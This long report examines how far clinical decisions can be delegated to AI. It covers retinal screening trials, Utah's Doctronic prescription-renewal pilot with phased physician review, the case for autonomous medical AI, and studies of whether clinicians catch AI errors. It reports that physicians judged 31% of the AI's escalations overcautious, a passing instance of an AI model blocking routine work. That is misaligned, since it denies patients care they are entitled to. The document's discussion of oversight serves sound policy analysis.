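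*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff ran the camera after brief training, so the trial tested the system with the kind of staff who would use it. The trial compared the software's results with a specialist reading centre's grading of a more extensive set of images of the same eyes. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, missing 25, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. Those rates, about 87% and 90%, exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the investigators had set beforehand.

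The software is authorised only for adults aged 22 and over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with a specified camera. People with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters need an eye examination instead. The software does not prescribe treatment, and a specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. A missed case is worse because the patient may go a year without another check.

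Later studies support both delegation and the concerns about it. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to either AI screening at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. These patients were younger than the authorised age range, and a trial is the right way to test whether a system can serve people outside its limits.

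But accuracy in one place may not hold in another. Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, ran seven algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. The algorithms caught between about 51% and 86% of diseased patients. A hospital that chose one of these systems based on marketing material could have missed nearly half its cases. The obvious remedy is to run any new system silently on local patients before anyone relies on it, which takes time but requires no new methods.

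### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Retinal screening ends in a referral, but Utah has tested the same approach on prescriptions, with a renewal agent much like the one in the running example. The agent comes from Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians.

SB 149, a 2024 law, created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allows the state to suspend particular rules while a company tests a product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must do this with the agency that regulates the industry, which for prescribers is the Division of Professional Licensing. The three parties signed their contract in October 2025, although the published text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

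Under the agreement, the Division will not enforce the ban on unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal. It also grants relief to the clinician named on the prescription, provided that clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Other laws still apply, and an injured patient can still seek any legal remedy against the company. Utah can agree only to limit its own enforcement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

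The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. About 190 medicines are eligible, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and diabetes tablets. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The state says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes lisinopril, metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone, which doctors ordinarily monitor with blood tests.

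A patient who wants a renewal goes through these steps:

1. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a Utah-licensed clinician.
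4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests.
5. If her answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to her pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. If they do not, or if they conflict, a physician takes over.

The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. But if the software cannot match the name or read the label near the start, the patient gets a message that it cannot help and an email address for technical support. A patient with two tablets left needs a pharmacist or a doctor instead.

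Doctronic charges $4 for each prescription renewal and has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But its public terms of service included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the statement and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

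### Three phases of review

The agreement's main safeguard is that physicians withdraw from review gradually. In phase one, they review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy (A2). In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI releases renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly review of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. Phases two and three are both A3, but a mistake in phase two should surface soon after release, while one in phase three will usually surface only if it harms someone or falls in the sample.

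Reviewing 250 patients is a weak test for a list of about 190 medicines. That averages little more than one patient per drug, and common drugs will account for most of them, so some medicines could pass through phase one without a physician reviewing a single renewal. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, described a much stronger rule, under which doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the signed agreement does not contain it.

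In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, Utah Department of Commerce officials promised that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, as well as reach 250 patients, before it moves to phase two. The agreement lists measures, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no passing score. Companies may propose benchmarks, which the AI office and the regulator must approve before anyone signs, according to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Without a passing score for Doctronic, officials must judge after the fact what "consistent" means, while the company waits. A health system writing its own rule could avoid this by setting a passing score first, even a rough one.

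### The first five months

After about three months, the AI office reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its public page on the pilot, also disclosed that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system, although the office thought the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, so it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about multilingual support and round-the-clock service.

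TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the more informative five-month figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

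In about 6.5% of all cases, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted more information first. Not all of these were errors. According to State of Utah slides for the licensing board, the clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the risk in the disputed cases was generally mild. If two doctors reading the same file differ that often, no agent could match both.

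The trouble is that the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention it, the AI and the physician would agree and both might be wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also points out that the physicians worked for Doctronic and that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. Having a reviewer check the same requests against each patient's full chart would be a much better test, even for only fifty patients.

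If the AI released 1,000 renewals a month in phase three and the 9% rate held, physicians would have wanted more information about 90 of them. A 5–10% sample would be expected to include between four and nine of those 90.

### The missing chart

Doctronic's AI has access to what the patient tells it and what pharmacies have dispensed, but not routinely to her medical record. In the example, it would not have the receptionist's note about the woman's phone call, which the clinic's agent had but left out of its summary. It would, however, ask her directly about side effects, and she might well mention the dizziness.

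In its May memorandum, the AI office openly acknowledges the gap between the pharmacy data, which it calls "a fill record", and the chart, which it calls "a clinical narrative". It accepts that a missing chart matters most for long-term conditions, which the pilot targets, but argues that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal too. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they cannot see, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without calling the prescriber.

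These comparisons have some force, because an agent should be judged against the care patients actually get. But the emergency refill is a stopgap, limited to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the patient. An agent that renews 90 days at a time can keep a patient on the same unreviewed dose for most of a year, at least until the agreement's limit on repeat renewals sends her to a clinician. Blood pressure is the most important measurement for a patient who asks for lisinopril, and Drug Topics (2026) objects that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take it.

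The office considered requiring access to the patient's chart or, failing that, a free telehealth visit, but rejected this because it would exclude patients who decline the visit or have no regular doctor (an estimated 22% of Utah adults). It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the free visit, and note the reason when they refuse. It decided this partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That review ends with phase one, so the office would need to reconsider the requirement before phase two.

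The memorandum also shows authority being reduced, as the position requires. After criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients on blood thinners would answer screening questions about bleeding before each refill, and any "yes" would go to a physician. For chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, Doctronic would need a recent blood test on file and a physician visit at around day 90. The state's slides mention the removal of one drug, while HealthDay reports two.

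These changes came after launch, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) thought they should have come before it. In April, the board complained that the state had told it about the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires reassessment and asked for immediate suspension. Officials refused the next day, saying that a physician still reviewed every decision. This was a fair defence of phase one, but the board was concerned about what happens when that review stops. The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare described it after the May results, and HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the programme. The agreement had a first term of twelve months from signing in October 2025 and allows one extension of up to a year.

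### Scope that widens

Critics of bounded delegation doubt that the bounds will last. In commentary quoted by TechTarget, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change a system substantially after an institution has accepted it, without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

The Utah agreement guards against one version of this. Doctronic may not renew drugs outside the list or use the waiver for other services, and only the director of the AI office can approve changes to the protocol, in writing and after consulting the Division. The agreement is weaker on software changes. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic promises continuous improvement, including feeding clinical outcomes into the AI's training. The review plan does not require a retrained system to return to phase one. By the AMA's reasoning, a significant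 update should at least prompt a review of how much authority the system has.

Scope can also widen by precedent. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots that Utah announced on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will issue first prescriptions for acne. Nolla's AI can start new treatment, although the state had stressed in January that Doctronic's would not. Physicians review Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and retrospectively each week for the next 400, less than half of Doctronic's numbers.

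Still, this is not quite the slide that critics fear. Nolla's pilot covers eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, so lighter review is consistent with matching scrutiny to risk. The state also seems to have learned from what happened in the spring. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the licensing board before approval and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, while August AI and Expect Fitness need written permission before they reduce human oversight. An application that cited Doctronic's 91% as proof that AI can prescribe safely would be worrying, because that figure comes from renewals that physicians checked before release.

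Doctronic made a similar leap in its own application. Its main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly treats new, short-lived complaints. Whether a 61-year-old should stay on the same dose of lisinopril for another 90 days depends on how her blood pressure and kidneys have changed over months, and an evaluator can learn little about how well the AI makes that decision from how it treats a sore throat.

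### Who gains from more autonomy

Doctronic probably loses money on every renewal that a physician reviews, because a $4 fee covers very little of a physician's time. It therefore has a reason to want phase one to end, and its own doctors supply most of the evidence for that decision until the independent review reports. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the founders were already in talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. One founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the five-month results fall far short of supporting that claim.

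The licensing board accused the state of letting financial motives override safety. Officials replied that Utah has no interest in any company's profits, which may well be true. But the AI office lists both fostering innovation and protecting the public as objectives, and it has staked its reputation on a first-in-the-nation pilot that it would find awkward to cancel. The office has been patient so far. It wrote that it would eventually like to see fewer overcautious escalations from the AI, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen".

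The same pressure exists inside a health system. In the earlier example, moving 200 renewals a day from A2 to A3 would free about a hundred minutes of clinicians' time, and the manager who wants those minutes may also sit on the committee that sets the level. It would be sensible to give the decision to people whose budgets do not depend on it and to have them choose the pass mark before the first results arrive. Contracts also matter, because a clinic that signed a non-disclosure agreement used to hide flaws or patient harm could follow its own agent's record but would learn nothing from the mistakes the same product made elsewhere. Standing AMA policy, as Tyroch reprints it, would deny payment for AI systems whose vendors use such agreements.

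## The case for AI acting without a clinician in the decision

Supporters of bounded delegation would relax physician review as the evidence improves. A third group expects that, for some tasks, this review will start to harm patients. If this group is right, even A4 agents should eventually work without a clinician in the decision.

The best-known statement of this view is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), the JAMA opinion piece that Whyte answered in August. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, and the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Vinod Khosla used to tell Emanuel that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel dismissed this as nonsense. He began to reconsider about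 a year ago, after reading a book by Robert Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who is now one of the opinion piece's critics.

### Why a reviewer might do harm

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reviews studies published since January 2024 and concludes that large language models already surpass physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's experimental chatbot AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. A Microsoft system was correct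 about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, although the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

The viewpoint also cites a 2023 randomised trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted patients' insulin doses. Patients using the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. This trial deserves the most weight because it followed real patients over time, but it tested a narrow dosing task, much like the one UpDoc performs within limits set by clinicians.

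The paper expects the gap between AI and physicians to widen from both sides. Most of the studies left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and physicians who rely on AI may lose skill, as some endoscopists seem to have done. The paper also argues that supervision will backfire, citing pooled experiments in which adding a human to a better-performing machine made the results worse. In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

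When an agent is very accurate, clinician review can add more errors than it prevents. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 renewal decisions and gets 9,990 right. A clinician who catches half of its ten mistakes prevents five errors, but if she also wrongly overrules one in a thousand of the correct decisions, she adds about ten. With an agent that is right only 90% of the time, the same clinician would prevent 500 errors and add nine.

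None of the diagnostic results above is close to 99.9%, but the argument can hold without that accuracy. On the cases where o3 was right 60% of the time and internists 16%, a doctor who overruled the model would usually have been wrong. A weakness of the calculation is that it counts all errors equally. If a clinician needlessly delays a sound renewal to ask for a blood test, the patient waits a few extra days, whereas a wrong dose could put her in hospital. A reviewer might therefore add more errors than she removes and still do more good than harm.

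### The forecast for 2030

The viewpoint predicts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive work "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". The forecast excludes physical procedures such as surgery and childbirth. Emanuel told Southwick that widespread use would also require arrangements for regulation, liability and payment, and that none of these exists yet. The medical reference service epocrates notes that reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician.

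Two of the authors, Vinod and Neal Khosla, stand to gain if their forecast comes true. Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, an online primary care company that Neal runs. Curai still employs clinicians for prescriptions and complex cases, according to TecnoAndroid. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a poor defence of such conflicts of interest, but the AMA also represents people whose work is at stake. The sensible response is to check the studies, and Wachter, who has no evident reason to flatter the Khoslas, accepts much of what they conclude.

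### When the alternative is no care

A separate argument is that AI could help patients who cannot see a doctor in time, even if it is no better than a doctor. If a patient's tablets will run out before she can get an appointment, the agent only has to be better than going without, or than care that arrives two months late. *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (Reason, 2026) quotes a mild version of this argument from Utah's AI office, which predicts that automating routine renewals could "expand patient access". *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) mentions a McKinsey report that asserts AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Even a fraction of that would matter to people who now wait months, but a consultancy's estimate of what AI can do is weak evidence that it can do it safely.

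The argument is strong for patients who would not otherwise see a doctor. But an agent open to everyone will also attract people who would have seen a doctor and use the agent because it is quicker. For them, the fair comparison is still with a doctor. The agent also needs somewhere to send patients it cannot help, because a better diagnosis of a heart attack does not improve the patient's care if the town has no hospital.

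Cheap AI could also weaken the case for hiring clinicians in places that lack them. Rajiva Gupta, writing in the Hindustan Times, wants AI to extend primary care in parts of India with few specialists, but warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. Health systems could address both concerns by authorising the agent for a fixed period in areas with a documented shortage while continuing to recruit clinicians.

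### What H.R. 238 would permit

US federal law generally requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the US Congress, would extend that phrase to AI. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, sets two conditions. A state statute must authorise the AI to prescribe the drug involved, and the Food and Drug Administration must have approved, cleared or authorised the AI under one of four sections of federal law. These include premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials; 510(k) clearance, which requires only substantial equivalence to a product already on the market; and emergency authorisation.

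If both conditions were met, the bill would not require a clinician at any point. It does not specify drugs, medical conditions or settings (office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. David Schweikert, *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA approved drugs*, 2025), and it has no provisions on monitoring, liability or payment. States could decline to pass the necessary statute, and hospitals could decline to use the products.

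Utah's pilot would probably fail the first condition, because it rests on a regulator's promise not to enforce the licensing law. An Iowa bill that House lawmakers advanced in March comes closer to meeting it. According to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), the bill would license providers of AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision. A lobbyist for the Cicero Institute, the conservative think tank behind the model legislation, argued that such AI could close gaps in underserved areas. An independent physicians' group wants a trained human as a safety check, so it opposed the bill.

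Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicySoup, a bill-tracking site, still listed it there in July 2026. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2023*, which had the same operative text, never became law, and H.R. 238 will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. A newer Senate proposal, the PATIENT AI Act, is a discussion draft open for comment until 1 December. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the draft would create a payment pathway for AI tools and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis.

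### From written cases to patients

Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform humans when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may then get in the way. He doubts whether patients can supply those facts, since they usually do not know which details matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary.

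Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer him in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They object that the laypeople in the study were describing someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could reach the AI as a bad headache. This is a fair criticism if the study is used to judge how AI would do with patients who speak for themselves. But parents describe their children's symptoms, and carers speak for people with dementia, so a clinic's agent would often hear from an intermediary too.

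Some evidence comes from real cases. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1-preview reached the exact or a very close diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending doctors. The model worked from triage notes, so a person had already seen the patient and decided what to write down.

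In Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best example, a study of 461 real visits, the AI questioned patients itself through an online chat, rather than working from curated facts, and then recommended treatment. Physicians who saw the same patients made worse recommendations, even though they had access to the AI's. This is a serious result, but it does not show how patients would have fared under the AI alone, because physicians remained involved in their care.

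Better recommendations may not make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The tool advised clinicians, so supporters of autonomous AI could blame the hybrid arrangement, but that does not answer Ranji's demand for trials that measure outcomes. In *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (The Blaze, 2026), an internist goes further and faults the viewpoint for citing no double-blind, placebo-controlled trials. Blinding and placebos make little sense when one of the treatments is care from a doctor, but it is reasonable to ask for randomised trials that count deaths and hospital admissions.

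Written cases leave out difficulties that could arise with the woman in the renewal example. Her blood pressure should be measured lying down and then standing up to investigate her dizziness. An agent could talk her through this if she owns a cuff, but many patients do not. A written case also usually fixes what the patient wants at the start, whereas she might tell the agent that she wants to stop the tablets and decide two days later that she would rather try a lower dose. Emanuel accepts that AI needs more testing in real clinics and blames the shortage of trials on the lack of rules for liability and payment, but lawmakers may well want to see the trials before they write the rules.

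### Averages and rare severe errors

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite research that puts wrong diagnoses by doctors at about 12 million a year. Strictly speaking, then, healthcare already tolerates significant errors, although the cardiologist Eric Topol, who calls himself an AI optimist, told Hiltzik (2026) in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* that it "can't tolerate" them. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Death by AI* that people fixate on vivid failures when they should ask how AI performs compared with the alternatives.

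Bloom is right about the comparison, but it requires more than an average. Suppose clinicians make 500 mistakes in 10,000 dose decisions, two of them severe, while an agent makes 100, five of them severe. The agent is the worse choice for anyone who thinks a severe mistake does more harm than about 134 minor ones. A study of 461 visits would probably include none of these severe mistakes.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping a doctor in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. The analogy is less helpful than it looks because a crash is usually obvious at once and somebody records it. But if an agent keeps a patient on a dose that slowly damages her kidneys, the harm may surface months later in another hospital, where nobody connects it to the agent.

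### Accountability without a deciding clinician

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's licensing board, has asked who would be liable for problems after an automated refill. A hospital or vendor can accept liability in advance and insure against it, so compensating a patient is easier than explaining the decision to her. If an A4 agent raises the woman's dose and she faints, a medical director can explain why the hospital trusted the agent and show what data it used, but cannot honestly claim to have weighed her case. Some patients will accept that, and others will think, like Knight at the AMA, that they were owed a person's judgement.

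Discipline also works differently for software. Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have proposed licensing autonomous AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Suspending a doctor removes one person from practice, but suspending a widely used model could halt care at hundreds of clinics on the same day. A licensing board may hesitate for that reason, which makes it more important that each hospital has a named person with the power to switch off its own agent.

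### What an institution would still have to do

An institution that accepted the viewpoint would still have to authorise one task at a time, because the argument applies only where AI alone gives better care than the available alternatives. Before claiming that the agent outperforms its clinicians, the institution would need to compare the agent working alone with those clinicians, both with and without the agent's help. If it justified the agent as a way to widen access, it would need to know which patients would otherwise go without care.

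For an A4 version of the renewal agent, the dozen clinics would have to decide how far it may raise or lower a dose, which drugs it may substitute, and what it does when a potassium result is missing. They would also need a clinician on call for the cases it hands over. Because nobody would read the routine cases, the clinics could not rely on a clinician to notice mistakes. They would have to follow patients for fainting, falls, kidney injury and emergency visits, and contact those who stopped replying.

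Emanuel concedes that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. If he is also right that doctors lose skill by relying on AI, they will become a weaker backup every year unless the clinics keep some renewals for clinicians to handle without AI.

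## Whether clinician review catches an agent's errors

All three positions on delegation depend on assumptions about how well clinicians review an agent's work. People who want a clinician to approve every consequential act assume that she will notice most of the bad ones. Under bounded delegation, an agent reaches A3 partly by agreeing with its reviewers, so their judgement needs to be sound. Emanuel, who argues for removing the clinician, assumes that she makes the results worse. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions, mostly on diagnosis and with software that gives advice. Tests of agents that act in health records are a separate line of research.

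The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of the JAMA viewpoint, 75% of studies on algorithmic advice find "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use such advice that is strongest among experts. A reviewer who rejects drafts at random may look independent, but her review adds safety only if she can tell good drafts from bad ones.

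### What the timing of review allows

Clinician review can stop a wrong order from reaching the pharmacy only if it happens before the order is released. A clinician reading the chart at that point can spot a wrong dose, a drug interaction or a note about dizziness, but not a fact that nobody recorded or a potassium level that starts to rise six weeks later.

A check before release can still come too late if the patient has already heard the plan. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician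 finishes each field of the record. A prescription renewal agent that tells the patient her tablets are on the way before anyone has approved them would create the same awkwardness.

Reviewing an agent's output after release cannot prevent the first harm, but it can shorten that harm and reveal patterns. A reviewer might dismiss one summary that omits a phone call as a slip, but would suspect a software fault after seeing forty in a month. Alan, a telehealth company, has a general practitioner rate every chatbot reply within 15 minutes, and the doctor can edit the reply or take over the conversation. Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from the chatbot, which is sensible because 15 minutes is a long wait for someone with chest pain. For a prescription renewal, a check within the hour might let the clinic cancel the order before the pharmacist dispenses it.

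One clinician can also supervise many cases by watching totals and handling whatever the agent escalates. She could notice, for example, that renewals doubled after a software update. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, works partly this way. It passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This kind of supervision can miss errors the agent makes confidently. In the running example, the agent's summary gave no sign of doubt, so a supervisor who saw only escalated cases would never have seen the woman's request.

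### Physicians given wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias directly, by giving physicians some advice that was wrong on purpose. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomised 72 physicians with training in AI to two groups. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

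Reviewers blinded to group assignment scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably help, though the benefit could be barely noticeable or quite large. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues because physicians received them together. The score measures the quality of reasoning, not how often physicians caught errors.

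A clinic could copy the idea by having a second model rate each renewal draft. But if that model reads the same summary as the clinician, and the summary omits the phone call, it will give the draft a green light.

The same team's first trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, suggests why physicians need such help. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They received six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group was offered error-free suggestions from the model, while the other was offered suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

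These physicians had more preparation than most hospital staff are likely to get, and they were free not to use the tool. Still, the comparison group received error-free advice rather than no advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad suggestions with any benefit from good ones. The trial therefore doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. It was also small. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the published summary lists 44.

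Earlier research mostly compared physicians with and without a model. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, using either conventional resources alone or a language model as well (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Access to the model did not improve their accuracy (ConsultantLive, *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*). Models have changed a great deal since then, and the study did not test whether physicians notice when the model is wrong.

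### Clinicians who set good advice aside

AI Consult reverses the roles in the renewal example. The clinician decides first, then the software checks her decision and shows a green, yellow or red signal. She must open a red alert before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a generative AI decision support tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in Kenya (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers hold three-year diplomas and provide much of the country's primary care. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study appears to be the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited.

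The trial's findings on red alerts are more relevant to clinician review. An expert panel examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged only 28.4% of these responses justified.

Supporters of autonomous AI could fairly cite that figure against human oversight, but it is not conclusive, because a clinician may know that the patient cannot pay for a test or has already tried the drug, and may not write it down. It is also odd that clinicians set aside so much good advice without visible harm to patients. Perhaps the advice mattered less than the panel thought, or 14 days of follow-up was too short to show the harm. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the tool.

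A study in Kano, Nigeria, comes closer to measuring whether people can filter a model's suggestions. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, followed 660 visits to two clinics. For each patient:

1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it or left it alone.
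3. A physician examined the same patient separately and wrote their own plan.
4. The physician then assessed both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which one the model had influenced.

The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, even though the researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed. They may have lacked the knowledge to judge it, since they were not doctors and many of the patients were outside their usual scope. They also knew that a physician would treat the patient, which may have made them less careful. A physician reviewing lisinopril renewals should do better, but the study gives no reason to assume that adding a human reviewer is enough to catch errors.

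In the study, university physicians who read the notes afterwards also preferred the plans written with the model's help. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory results did not show better treatment either. A reviewer who sees only the notes may therefore end up rating the notes rather than the care. Utah's pilot has this weakness, since its physicians judge renewals from information that the AI gathered.

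The best-known result from Penda comes from Korom and colleagues' study of 39,849 visits, which preceded the randomised trial. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. But the physicians who counted the errors were reading notes, so some of the gain may reflect better documentation. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the work and took part in the analysis.

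### Physicians reviewing an agent's drafts

Google's study of physicians overseeing its chatbot AMIE is the closest experiment to A2 review. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version that may take a patient's history but not give individual medical advice. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios over text chat. After each chat, g-AMIE wrote a clinical note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

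An experienced primary care physician then reviewed the case on a screen that showed the note, the draft message and the full transcript. The physician could edit any part of the drafts and had to approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, human clinicians took histories under the same restrictions, and the reviewers did not know whose work they were reading.

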